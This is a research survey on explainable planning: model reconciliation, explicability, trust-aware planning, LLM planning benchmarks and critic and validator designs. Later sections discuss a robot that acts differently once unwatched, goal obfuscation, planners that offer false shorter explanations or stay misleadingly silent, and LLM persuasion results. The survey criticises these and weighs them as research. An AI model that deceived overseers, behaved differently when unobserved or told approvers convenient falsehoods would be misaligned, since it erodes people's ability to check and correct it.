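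The method represents a less expert person's mental model as an abstraction of the system's model, here meaning the same model with some facts deleted. In a simplified version of the rover problem, the operator may be unaware of three battery thresholds (25%, 50% and 75%) and of whether the rover's sample store is full. The system starts without information about which of these she is missing. In her question, she suggests driving directly to a rock and sampling it. She presumably wouldn't suggest a plan that fails in her own model, so the system can discard every candidate model in which this plan fails, which leaves six.

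It then looks for the fewest facts that would make her suggestion fail even in the simplest of those six. More detailed models permit fewer plans, so the suggestion will fail in them as well. Here it needs only the fact that sampling a rock requires a battery level above 75%. The operator doesn't have to hear about the other thresholds or the store.

This problem is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than finding a shortest explanation of why a plan is optimal. The system has to refute only the alternatives the person names.

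The method assumes that a beginner's model is incomplete but never wrong. Deleting facts from a planning model removes obstacles, so such a beginner can only overestimate what is possible. Real beginners also underestimate it. An operator might wrongly believe, for example, that the rover can't drive in a sandstorm, and no deletion from the rover's model would produce that belief. Sreedharan and colleagues say their framework could be extended to people who are mistaken as well as inexpert.

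### Whether people explain plans by abstraction

Deleting details can also show why one plan costs more than another. Suppose the bridge has reopened with a weight limit. A small truck can deliver the package over the bridge at a cost of 6, but the dispatcher wants to use a large truck, which is too heavy for the bridge and has to go by the market at a cost of 9. If we delete the weight limit from the planning model, both trucks can deliver for 6, so the weight limit caused the difference.

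Two measures help to separate good deletions from bad ones:

Convergence = 1 − (difference in cost after the deletion) / (difference before it)

Perturbation = (change in the cost of the original plan) / (its original cost)

Deleting the weight limit gives a convergence of 1 − 0/3 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/6 = 0. Making all driving free would also remove the difference, because both plans would then cost 2 for loading and unloading, but the perturbation would be 4/6, or about 0.67. The explanation "Using the large truck would cost the same if driving were free" is true but explains very little.

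In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, presented at the planning field's main conference in 2026, Krarup, Coles and colleagues examined whether people explain plans in this way. They recruited 20 people online, with occupations ranging from carer to data scientist, and gave each four tasks: delivering food, photographing planets and stars with a satellite, building houses, and running a rover. Participants saw the best plan for each task, then explained in writing why an extra constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. They did this twice per task, which produced 160 explanations.

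The researchers could match 151 of the 160 explanations, or 94%, to at least one deletion from the planning model. Of the 265 deletions they found, 159 removed the difference between the plans entirely, 127 of them without changing the cost of the original plan. Another 58 removed part of the difference, and 48 had no effect on it. People gave a cause in 123 explanations and only described how the plans differed in the other 37. The researchers had also expected most people to name a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 matched explanations did, which doesn't support a preference for single causes.

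The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted a deletion whenever someone mentioned a relevant feature of the task, even in a description such as "the rover has to drive three times instead of twice". It is hard to explain a plan without mentioning any feature of the task. The quality of the deletions is more informative. People usually picked features that fully accounted for the difference.

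They also made mistakes. In the satellite task, many blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite can do this while doing something else. A program that imitates human explanations should therefore copy the way people explain things but check that what it says is correct.

Krarup and colleagues built the findings into a program that searches for deletions with high convergence and low perturbation. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, the program's fastest version averaged 218 seconds to find a deletion that removed the whole difference, compared with 323 seconds without guidance. That is too slow for a conversation, and the tests used random constraints instead of people's real questions.

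### When the system has no words for its reasons

All these methods need a planning model whose facts a person can read. A system that learned to act by trial and error may have no such facts. In a video game, for example, it may work directly from the console's memory, where no single number means "skull" to a player.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, leave such a system unchanged and build a small planning model in the user's own words. In their version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system plans to jump over a skull and reach a key, at a cost of 20. A player asks why the character doesn't walk left, which would make it run into the skull.

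1. The system starts with concepts that people use for the game, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and their opposites. For each concept, a program learns a detector from examples of game states with and without it.
2. The system simulates the player's suggestion and finds the first action that fails, which is walking left beside the skull.
3. It lists every concept that is absent at that moment. Any of them might be the missing precondition.
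4. It tries the same action in many similar states. If the action works in a state where a listed concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, and the system crosses it off.
5. It reports a concept that remains: walking left requires that there be no skull on the left. If none remains, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

The system explains costs similarly. If the player suggests attacking the skull, it looks for concepts that make the attack costly and finds the lowest cost it has seen for the attack when they are present. It can answer that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, far more than the entire plan.

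A concept can pass this test by chance, especially if it is true in almost every state. Suppose the detectors are perfect and the system is initially 50% confident that a concept is a precondition. If the concept is true in a share *q* of all states, and in all *n* sampled states where the action worked, the confidence rises to 1/(1 + qⁿ). After ten samples, this is 99.9% for a concept that is true half the time, but only 53% for one that is true 99% of the time. The actual method allows for detector errors and can withhold explanations when its confidence is too low. In the experiments it always found the right concept, but its confidence was only 51% for one very common concept.

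The explanations helped people play. In a puzzle game where players had to turn on a switch before they could push a box, 23 students who read the missing precondition after an illegal move finished in 44 seconds on average. Another 25, who instead saw a picture highlighting the areas an AI player would attend to, took 134 seconds. The comparison favours the written explanation, since "the switch must be on" nearly gives away the solution.

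These explanations justify the system's route but don't show how the system chose it. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts could easily confirm what she already thinks, which is one reason they attach a confidence to each explanation.

### When either side may be wrong

A shared vocabulary also lets the person correct the system. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a dialogue in which neither side's model counts as the correct one. A person and a robot prepare a dinner party, and each may know things that the other doesn't. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot speaks up when she does something it didn't predict. From her reply, a language model works out who is missing which fact. The robot then either updates its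 own planning model or tells her the fact and asks her to repeat it. The process ends when each can predict the other's behaviour closely enough:

d(πᴴ⁽ᴿ⁾, πᴿ) < ε and d(πᴿ⁽ᴴ⁾, πᴴ) < ε.

Here πᴿ is how the robot will act and πᴴ⁽ᴿ⁾ is how the person expects it to act. The other pair is how the person will act and how the robot expects the person to act. In each pair, *d* measures how far the two differ, and ε is the largest tolerable difference.

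Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment but report no results. It would cover only cases in which everything both sides believe is true, so combining their facts gives the correct model. It would not cover a dispatcher who says the bridge is open when the system's model lists it as closed. Those beliefs can't be combined, so someone has to check the bridge. The stopping rule doesn't reliably expose mistakes either, because two partners who share a mistake can predict each other perfectly.

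The wheelchair robot in the previous section settles such contradictions by accepting what the user says. Besch and colleagues tested it on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. When an object was missing from the robot's model of the scene, its explanation was always correct. It identified the right unmet precondition in 79% of cases, and its suggestions for recovery, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right in 78%.

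Many of the errors about preconditions came from the robot's vocabulary. Its database listed a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy from 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

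If a language model could guess what a dispatcher believes, designers could skip much of this work. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested GPT-4 on this using 20 descriptions of robots at work. They asked, for example, whether a human observer would expect the robot's plan or could tell where it was going. GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people.

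Verma and colleagues then added to each description that the observer couldn't see the robot. This made "can't say" the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. Of 20 people who watched a blurred video of a Fetch robot, 15 answered correctly. Adding irrelevant details also lowered GPT-4's scores. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's apparent understanding of other minds was an illusion.

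They used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and later evidence is more mixed. In a survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, Hieu Minh Nguyen reports that language models match adults on some standard tests of reasoning about beliefs but fail when researchers make small changes to the tests. Nguyen also cites experiments in which researchers found representations of other people's beliefs inside the models and altered these representations, which changed the models' answers.

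Those tests mostly supply the relevant information, whereas a planning system has to find it out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations. A persuader had to get a simple program, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. It changed its choice only if it received facts relevant to its assigned values. Giving it every fact would lead it to choose the wrong proposal, so the persuader had to know which facts the target already had and which values it had been assigned.

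| Persuader | Success when shown the target's knowledge and values | Success when it had to find them out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed up to about 10% of the time. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 on average, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5). Moore and colleagues note that o3's failures could also come from weak planning over several steps or from the target's unhelpful manner. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

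But o3 didn't need an accurate picture of people's beliefs to persuade them. In a second experiment, people played the target's role, and o3 succeeded in 51% of the games in which it had to find out what they knew and wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders. In a third, o3 also did better than human persuaders at changing people's real opinions, although the difference was significant only when the persuaders could see the targets' answers to survey questions.

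A dispatcher's acceptance of a language model's explanation therefore doesn't show that the model inferred her beliefs correctly. For now, it seems safer to keep the set of possible mental models in a separate program and use the language model to phrase questions and interpret her answers. The separate program can also choose the questions. o3 did well when it was given the target's beliefs, and such a program could supply them.

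## Choosing between expected behaviour and explained behaviour

A system that can estimate what someone believes can avoid some explanations by doing what that person expects. The expected plan is often less efficient than the best one, so designers have to decide how much efficiency to give up for a shorter explanation.

### Three ways to be easy to follow

Researchers have used several overlapping words for behaviour that observers find easy to follow. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate three meanings.

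- **Explicable** behaviour is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
- **Legible** behaviour shows early on which goal the system is pursuing, to an observer who doesn't know.
- **Predictable** behaviour lets an observer who knows the goal tell from the first steps what the rest will be.

These can require different routes. Suppose a truck in another town is going from the depot to the hospital and can't turn back. An onlooker who doesn't know its destination thinks it may be going to the farm. The numbers are the costs of the roads.

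```
depot --2-- canal  --2-- hospital  (by either of two streets)
                   --2-- farm
depot --3-- square --2-- hospital  (by one street)
                   --2-- farm
depot --3-- park   --3-- hospital  (by either of two streets)
```

| Route | Cost to the hospital | Possible destinations after the first road | Ways to finish the trip to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 4 | 2 | 2 |
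| Square | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Park | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The canal route is the most explicable because it is the cheapest. The park route is the most legible because the truck can't reach the farm from there. The square route is the most predictable because only one street leads from the square to the hospital. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses predictability as the probability that an observer assigns to the rest of the plan. That probability is 1 at the square and would be 1/2 for each street at the canal.

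Legibility and predictability are mainly useful while a plan is under way, whereas people can also judge afterwards whether a plan was explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicable behaviour becomes less important as people get used to a system's quirks. Legible and predictable behaviour stay useful even if people and the system share the entire planning model, because people still have to coordinate with the system. Communication can reduce the need for either, as when a truck has a destination sign and so doesn't have to go by the park to show where it is heading.

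### Measuring explicability

If the system has an estimate of the person's mental model, it can measure how far a plan is from being explicable by its extra cost in that model:

C(π, Mᴿₕ) − C*(Mᴿₕ).

For the dispatcher who thinks the bridge is open, the market plan has a gap of 9 − 6 = 3, compared with 0 for a perfectly explicable plan.

Often no such estimate exists, and researchers have tried to learn explicability from people's judgments instead. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), people label each action with the task it serves, such as collecting or storing a sample. An action the observer can't label counts as inexplicable, and a plan's score is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, and the planner uses the predicted score alongside cost when it searches.

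One test of this used a robot that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks are heavy, but people can't see that. The robot's optimal plan may build on top of a heavy block instead of moving it, which takes more moves and looks wasteful. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight towers. They could label 97% of the actions in the plans designed to be explicable and 78% of those in the optimal plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92.

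In a separate simulation, a planetary rover collected samples and a fixed rule stood in for the human observer. Plans chosen to make the next task easy to predict were modestly longer, by between 0.4% and 12%.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people can label an action without expecting it. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, a robot that has to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. Anyone could say what smashing the bulbs was for, but few people would expect the robot to do it.

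*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi et al., 2016) instead compares the system's plan with plans from an explicit mental model. For a self-driving car, the researchers built this model from a questionnaire. All 20 participants said, for example, that the car should signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions on which participants disagreed.

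The comparison uses three distances. One looks only at which actions the plans contain:

1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan).

One distance compares the actions in two plans, so it is 0 between a car that signals before changing lanes and one that signals afterwards. Another compares the states that the plans pass through, so it detects the difference. The third compares how actions enable later ones. A program then learned to combine the three distances to predict people's scores, and it accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores for the car.

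People scored the explicable plans higher than the optimal plans on all 13 new driving problems. In seven of the problems, the explicable plans were suboptimal. A second test used a delivery robot that could carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People preferred it to make two trips, which was suboptimal in the robot's model.

But the drink might spill over the device, and the robot's model doesn't account for that risk. The expected plan may therefore be better in practice, and a designer who treats it only as a concession to uninformed observers could miss a fault in the planning model. The result also shows how hard it is to separate what people expect from what they would like, which Chakraborti and colleagues see as a weakness in both sets of experiments. They also doubt that a model learned from many people's labels will fit any one person well.

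### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

A system can also combine the two approaches, by accepting some extra cost and explaining the rest. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, have the planner choose a plan π and an explanation ε together so as to minimise

|ε| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ)).

Here |ε| is the number of corrections to the person's mental model. The difference in brackets is how much more the plan costs than the best plan in the system's model. The weight α sets how many corrections one unit of extra cost is worth. The plan must work in the system's model and be optimal in the person's model once she has heard the explanation.

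Suppose a flood closed every short route to the hospital, and the dispatcher thinks they are still closed. She expects the truck to take a long detour that costs 16. In the system's model, the market road has reopened, and a delivery by that route costs 9. The tunnel and the roads at either end have also reopened, and a delivery that way costs 7. The dispatcher would have to learn one fact to accept the market route and three to accept the tunnel. The last three columns show the total that the planner minimises, with the lowest in bold.

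| Plan | Corrections | Extra cost | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 9 | **0.9** | 4.5 | 18 |
| Market | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | **2** | 5 |
| Tunnel | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The choice changes from the detour to the market at α = 1/7 (about 0.14), where 9α = 1 + 2α. It changes from the market to the tunnel at α = 1, where 1 + 2α = 3.

To find the candidates, the program searches through versions of the person's model in order of the number of corrections, as it does for a minimally complete explanation. Whenever a model's optimal plan also works in the system's model, the program calculates the total for that plan and the corrections made so far, and keeps the pair with the lowest total. It stops at a model whose optimal plan is also optimal in the system's model, because a longer explanation couldn't reduce the plan's extra cost.

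In the flood example, the models differ in four facts, and the program examines all 11 models with fewer than three corrections before it can reach the tunnel. It has to search only once, because it can keep the candidates and recalculate their totals for a different α.

Searching for a plan and its explanation together can shorten the explanation even when the system must choose an optimal plan, because if several plans are optimal, it can pick the one that is easiest to explain. This approach can also handle cases where the expected plan is impossible. For example, if rubble blocks the route a commander expects, a search robot can clear some rubble elsewhere and explain one change to the map, or take its best route and explain three changes.

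The search is slow, although it runs before anyone asks a question. In tests, a quicker version that considers only one optimal plan in each model took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in 2 statements, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half when they differed in 10.

The 27 people who judged a robot's routes in the search-and-rescue study also saw some compromise plans. On average, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, the compromises cost 8.5 and needed one, and the fully expected plans cost 16 and needed none. With these averages, as α rises, the planner would switch from the expected plan to the compromise at α = 0.13 and to the best plan at α = 0.5.

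People asked for explanations of the compromises about as often as for the robot's best plans. This makes sense, because a compromise still looks wrong until the person has heard the correction. Compromises therefore shorten explanations but may not reduce how often people ask for them. The evidence is thin, since the comparison included only 12 responses to compromise plans. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more often, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

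### Expected plans first, surprising plans later

Someone who supervises a system for months may eventually stop checking every plan. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, designed a planner that takes this into account. While trust is low, the planner behaves as the supervisor expects or explains itself. When trust is high, it follows a more efficient plan that the supervisor doesn't expect, without explaining it.

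The method divides trust into levels, and ω is the probability that the supervisor watches the robot at a given level. If the robot follows the expected plan, trust rises by one level. If it follows a surprising plan, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − ω nobody watches, the robot reaches the goal, and trust rises as well. With probability ω the supervisor watches, and trust stays the same or falls. She may also stop the robot before it finishes. The expected cost of a surprising plan is

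(1 − ω) × (cost if nobody watches) + ω × (cost if the supervisor watches).

Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment that people watch 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. Suppose the tunnel plan has a cost of 7 if nobody watches, and 40 if a supervisor stops the truck and the delivery fails. At the lowest level, its expected cost is 0.28 × 7 + 0.72 × 40 = 30.8, compared with 16 for the detour. At the highest level, it is 0.77 × 7 + 0.23 × 40 = 14.6, so the tunnel is better. The full method also accounts for how each choice affects trust in later tasks. In most settings tested, it chose the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the cheapest plan at the two higher ones.

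The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, and they lost points if the robot failed. One group supervised the trust-aware robot. The other groups' robots either always did what participants expected, always followed the optimal plan, or chose between the two at random.

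After the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always followed its own optimal plan. Trust grew fastest with the robot that always did what people expected, but the difference between it and the trust-aware robot was not statistically significant. The researchers had excluded everyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, and this comparison seems to have included only 28 of the 42 people originally assigned to the two groups, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

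The reported average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always followed expectations. Most of this gap comes from one of the four tasks, in which the expected plan cost 500 and the lowest-cost plan 19. In the other three, the expected plan cost between 1.3 and 2.1 times as much as the lowest-cost one. Participants received the 500-cost task only at the highest trust level, so once the robot that always followed expectations had earned full trust, it incurred that cost in every later round. The gap would probably be much smaller in most real settings.

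More seriously, people may trust the robot for the wrong reasons. In this method, trust rises when a plan looks right or when nobody is watching, and neither is good evidence that the robot's surprising plans are sound. A dispatcher who has watched the truck take the detour ten times has learned only that it can drive the detour. If the tunnel floods again and the system's model isn't updated, the truck will take the tunnel when she is no longer checking.

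Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct but acknowledge that it may not be. They suggest, but did not test, giving the robot some uncertainty about its own model and a high penalty for failing while nobody watches, so that it doesn't lead the supervisor to trust it completely when it might be wrong. A designer could also validate every surprising plan against recent data and have someone inspect a random sample of these plans, however much the supervisor trusts the robot.

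### Hiding the goal

Kambhampati notes that one planning framework can be used either to make a system's goal clear or to hide it. For legible behaviour, the planner minimises the number of goals that fit what an observer has seen, and for obfuscation it maximises that number. On the map above, a driver who wants to hide the destination would avoid the park, because either of the other roads leaves both the hospital and the farm possible.

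This may not be enough if the observer has a copy of the planner, because she could run it with each possible destination and see which one produces the route she observed. Chakraborti and colleagues call a method secure if the observer sees the same thing whichever possible goal is the real one. Some deceptive plans go further and make a false goal look more likely than the true one.

Such methods have legitimate uses, for example hiding a valuable cargo's destination from thieves. But the planner can't distinguish a thief from a dispatcher, so the designer has to decide whom it may hide information from.

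### When the shortest explanation is false

If corrections no longer have to agree with the system's own model, the search used in model reconciliation can find a false explanation that satisfies the person and is shorter than the true one. Suppose a dispatcher thinks the bridge and the ferry are both available, but neither is. A true explanation needs two statements, one about each route. If both routes lead to the hospital's riverside gate, the system could instead make the single false statement that the gate is shut.

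Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, examined how people feel about such lies, in part because their own algorithms made them possible. They asked 147 people about two partners searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a partner takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, but falsely says that a single door is blocked instead of describing all the rubble. In another, a partner falsely reports that an area has already been searched, so that the other will search elsewhere. In a third, one partner blocks the other's path, forcing them to unlock a door that the first partner needs to use.

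Some participants imagined deceiving a human partner, some judged a robot that deceived a human, and the rest imagined deceiving a robot. Participants were split on the false report about the searched area. The false explanation had more support, with about 60% approving of it when the partner was a robot. Overall, people judged a robot that deceived a human much as they judged a human who did so. Support for the false explanation largely disappeared when participants learned that a human partner would find out.

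This is weak evidence that people would accept being deceived, because no participant took the role of the person deceived by a robot. Support fell when the deception would come to light, which suggests that many participants didn't expect their partners to agree to it.

The survey also offered an honest alternative, in which the partner could say that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected in the upper half of the map. This was true, although the partner hadn't reasoned in those terms when planning. Only 15% of respondents with a human partner objected. An accurate summary can therefore be about as short as a lie, and it is a sound justification even though it doesn't faithfully describe the planning process.

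The case for allowing white lies is that they can save time when communication is difficult, and in a rescue this could save lives. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this to medicine, where doctors have long withheld information for the patient's benefit. The Hippocratic texts advise doctors to conceal most things from patients, and placebos can relieve symptoms without containing an effective drug. Similar reasoning could justify white lies by a machine that has better information than its human partner.

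The same comparison provides several objections. A patient who doesn't know the truth can't properly consent to treatment. In 2004, a British court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. Lies also do cumulative harm, as the philosopher Sissela Bok has argued. Placebos depend on trust in doctors, which declines once people know that doctors deceive them. People who work with machines also lack the understanding patients have with doctors that their unequal relationship serves the patient's recovery and will then end.

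A planner is also poorly placed to judge whether a lie is harmless. It would have to know everything the person might do with the false belief, but it calculates only whether its own plan will look right. The dispatcher who thinks the riverside gate is shut may send an ambulance to another entrance. In the earthquake scenario, if the partner who reported an area as searched gets trapped before reaching it, nobody will look for survivors there.

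Good intentions are therefore not enough. Sreedharan and colleagues write in their book that systems should understand people's mental models without exploiting them "with intent to cause harm". This would still permit most white lies, which aren't meant to harm anyone. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie without referring to intent, as a false statement that a process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A planner that searches for whichever statement will get its plan approved comes close to meeting this definition, even if its designers had no wish to deceive. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, which concerns negotiation, makes the answer depend on whether the speaker has invited trust. By that standard, a bluff about price might be acceptable, but an explanation given to someone who has to approve a plan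 would have to be true.

Honesty of this kind is easier to enforce in a symbolic planner than in most systems. A program can check each statement against the planning model before the person sees it and reject any that contradict the model. A statement that passes this check may still be wrong about the world, but it will not contradict the system's own information.

This check doesn't detect misleading silence. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that a system could deceive people by conforming to their false expectations. In the flood example, a planner with a low α sends the truck on the detour without telling the dispatcher that the market road has reopened. She may then send her other drivers the long way round. The formula accounts for the truck's longer trip but not for the consequences of leaving her misinformed. One remedy is to let the truck take the detour when the dispatcher is busy,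 but send her a list of the reopened roads to read later.

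## When a language model writes the plan

The explanation methods described so far take their reasons from a planning model, and most use a symbolic planner to work them out. When a language model writes the plan, some of those reasons are still available, and which ones depends on what else the system contains.

### How well language models plan

The best evidence that language models can plan comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who first published their comparison in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They created 45 tasks in each of eight domains and gave each language model one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the symbolic planner Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results varied widely between domains.

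| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Painting floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Delivering packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
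| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Language models did best in domains where plans repeat similar steps. For the last column, the researchers replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string. This makes no difference to a symbolic planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names. Gemini's total fell from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. In four of the domains, Gemini's reasoning traces often identified the original puzzle despite the random names, so training on similar tasks may have helped it. In the other four, the traces never identified the puzzle, and Gemini solved only seven fewer tasks with the random names.

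The older view that language models can't plan was based on much weaker models. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024) reported that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. When they disguised the names in a block-stacking domain, none of the six models they tested solved more than about 4% of the problems. They concluded that language models were probably recalling similar plans from their training data instead of working plans out. That was a reasonable interpretation of those models, but it doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro's results.

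Symbolic planners still have clear advantages. Some guarantee optimal plans, which the comparison didn't measure because it counted any plan that worked. They also need far less computing power. The planners in the comparison used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory and solved many tasks in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models, needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

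Later results vary widely by model and by type of problem. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6 solved 98% of air travel problems but 56% of package delivery problems. GLM-5 solved 82% of block-stacking problems with disguised names but 23% of the delivery problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested several models on four sets of standard planning problems. Gemini-3-flash solved 97–99% of each set, while GPT-5.4 solved 7–49%.

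GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model than GPT-5.4, averaged 77% on the same four sets. This suggests that settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, may matter as much as the model itself. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in block-stacking problems, and a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%. But they limited its output to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens on one task. Newer models have replaced all the models named here, so these scores are probably a lower bound on what language models can do now. A designer would still have to test the exact model and settings on the tasks in question.

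### Checking a plan that the model has written

In the simplest design, a language model does the planner's job and a validator checks the result.

1. Someone supplies a planning model in PDDL.
2. The language model reads it and writes a plan.
3. The validator simulates the plan and rejects it if it fails.
4. A separate program explains the accepted plan, using only the plan and the planning model.

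Suppose the bridge is closed and a language model proposes the market route, which costs 9. The table lists some statements the system could make about this plan and what could check each one.

| Statement | What can check it |
|---|---|
| The plan gets the package to the hospital | The validator |
| This plan wouldn't work without the loading step | The validator, run again without that step |
| The plan that the dispatcher wrote out would fail | The validator, run on her plan |
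| No plan costs less than 9 | A planner that guarantees optimal plans |
| The language model chose this route because the bridge is closed | Only experiments on the language model |

The first three checks are quick, but the fourth needs a search, which may fail in the cases where a language model is most useful. Gemini solved at least 21 sandwich tasks for which Scorpion Maidu found no plan in 30 minutes. A planner that can't find any plan for a task can't prove that a given plan is the best one, and it may fail to find a plan that includes the dispatcher's suggestion. The system could prompt the language model for such a plan and validate the result, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that no such plan exists.

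The last statement is a process explanation. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks in the experiments with random names, so names affect how it finds plans. A justification would leave this out, because a plan's costs and preconditions are the same with either set of names. Nor would it help an engineer find out why the model does so badly with rovers.

### Letting critics send a plan back

A validator that only rejects plans discards the details of what is wrong with them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a design that returns this information to the language model. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on travel and scheduling problems in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024).

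1. The language model reads the request and proposes an itinerary.
2. A program called a format critic checks that other programs can read the itinerary.
3. Three more critics check the length of each stay, whether the flights exist, and whether the traveller is in the right city for each event.
4. If a critic objects, a controller sends the language model the request, the failed itinerary and the objections.
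5. The language model tries again, until every critic accepts the itinerary or ten rounds have passed.

Adding critics raised GPT-4o's success rate on a trip-planning benchmark from 3% to 40%. The gain would be smaller today, because La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini-3-flash solved 98% of a sample from the same benchmark without critics. The more lasting benefit is that the system never presents a plan as finished if a critic has rejected it.

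But passing the critics guarantees only that a plan meets the requirements they check. In another of Gundawar and colleagues' tests, the task was to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Apart from the format critic, the only critic checked whether each meeting was feasible, so it would have accepted a schedule with two meetings when five were possible. The researchers took their critics from the benchmark's own marking code, and few real tasks come with such code. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write critics, which worked equally well after small corrections. However, a language model that misunderstands a rule might make the same mistake in both the plan and the critic.

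Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check whether a plan is correct, from soft critics, which judge things like style or whether people would expect the plan. They let a language model act as a soft critic but not a hard one. People help build the critics and clarify the request, but they don't correct individual plans. Someone who keeps prompting until a plan looks right may be doing the planning without realising it.

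The record of objections is a useful source of explanations. If the first itinerary included a flight from Porto to Riga and a critic found no such flight, the system can give that as its reason for dropping the itinerary. This is a faithful process explanation because the objection caused the rejection. It doesn't explain why the language model suggested Riga after Porto. A traveller can also submit her own itinerary to the critics. If they find nothing wrong with it, the system has no grounds for claiming that its own is better.

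### Translating the request for a planner

In the third design, the language model only translates the request into PDDL, and a symbolic planner finds the plan. La Malfa and colleagues' system does this from end to end.

1. A language model turns the request into a structured list of agents, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL.
2. A planner tries to solve the problem, and a validator reports any errors.
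3. A language model reads the reports and chooses a repair, such as correcting the syntax or rereading the request for missing constraints.
4. After up to four rounds of repair, another language model puts the final plan into ordinary sentences.

With this system, GPT-5.4's success rate on the four sets of planning problems rose from 7–49% to 90–100%. Gemini-3-flash, which already solved nearly all of them, didn't improve. Neither model clearly benefited on scheduling problems, which mainly require satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions. These figures are approximate because GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its results varied by up to 12 percentage points when it marked the same answers again.

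Small models can also do the translation. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write PDDL. Paired with a planner, it solved 78% of the delivery problems, more than any of the much larger models that planned directly. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose the repairs in a system based on the one by La Malfa and colleagues. This cut the cost of choosing repairs from $0.18 to $0.004 per task.

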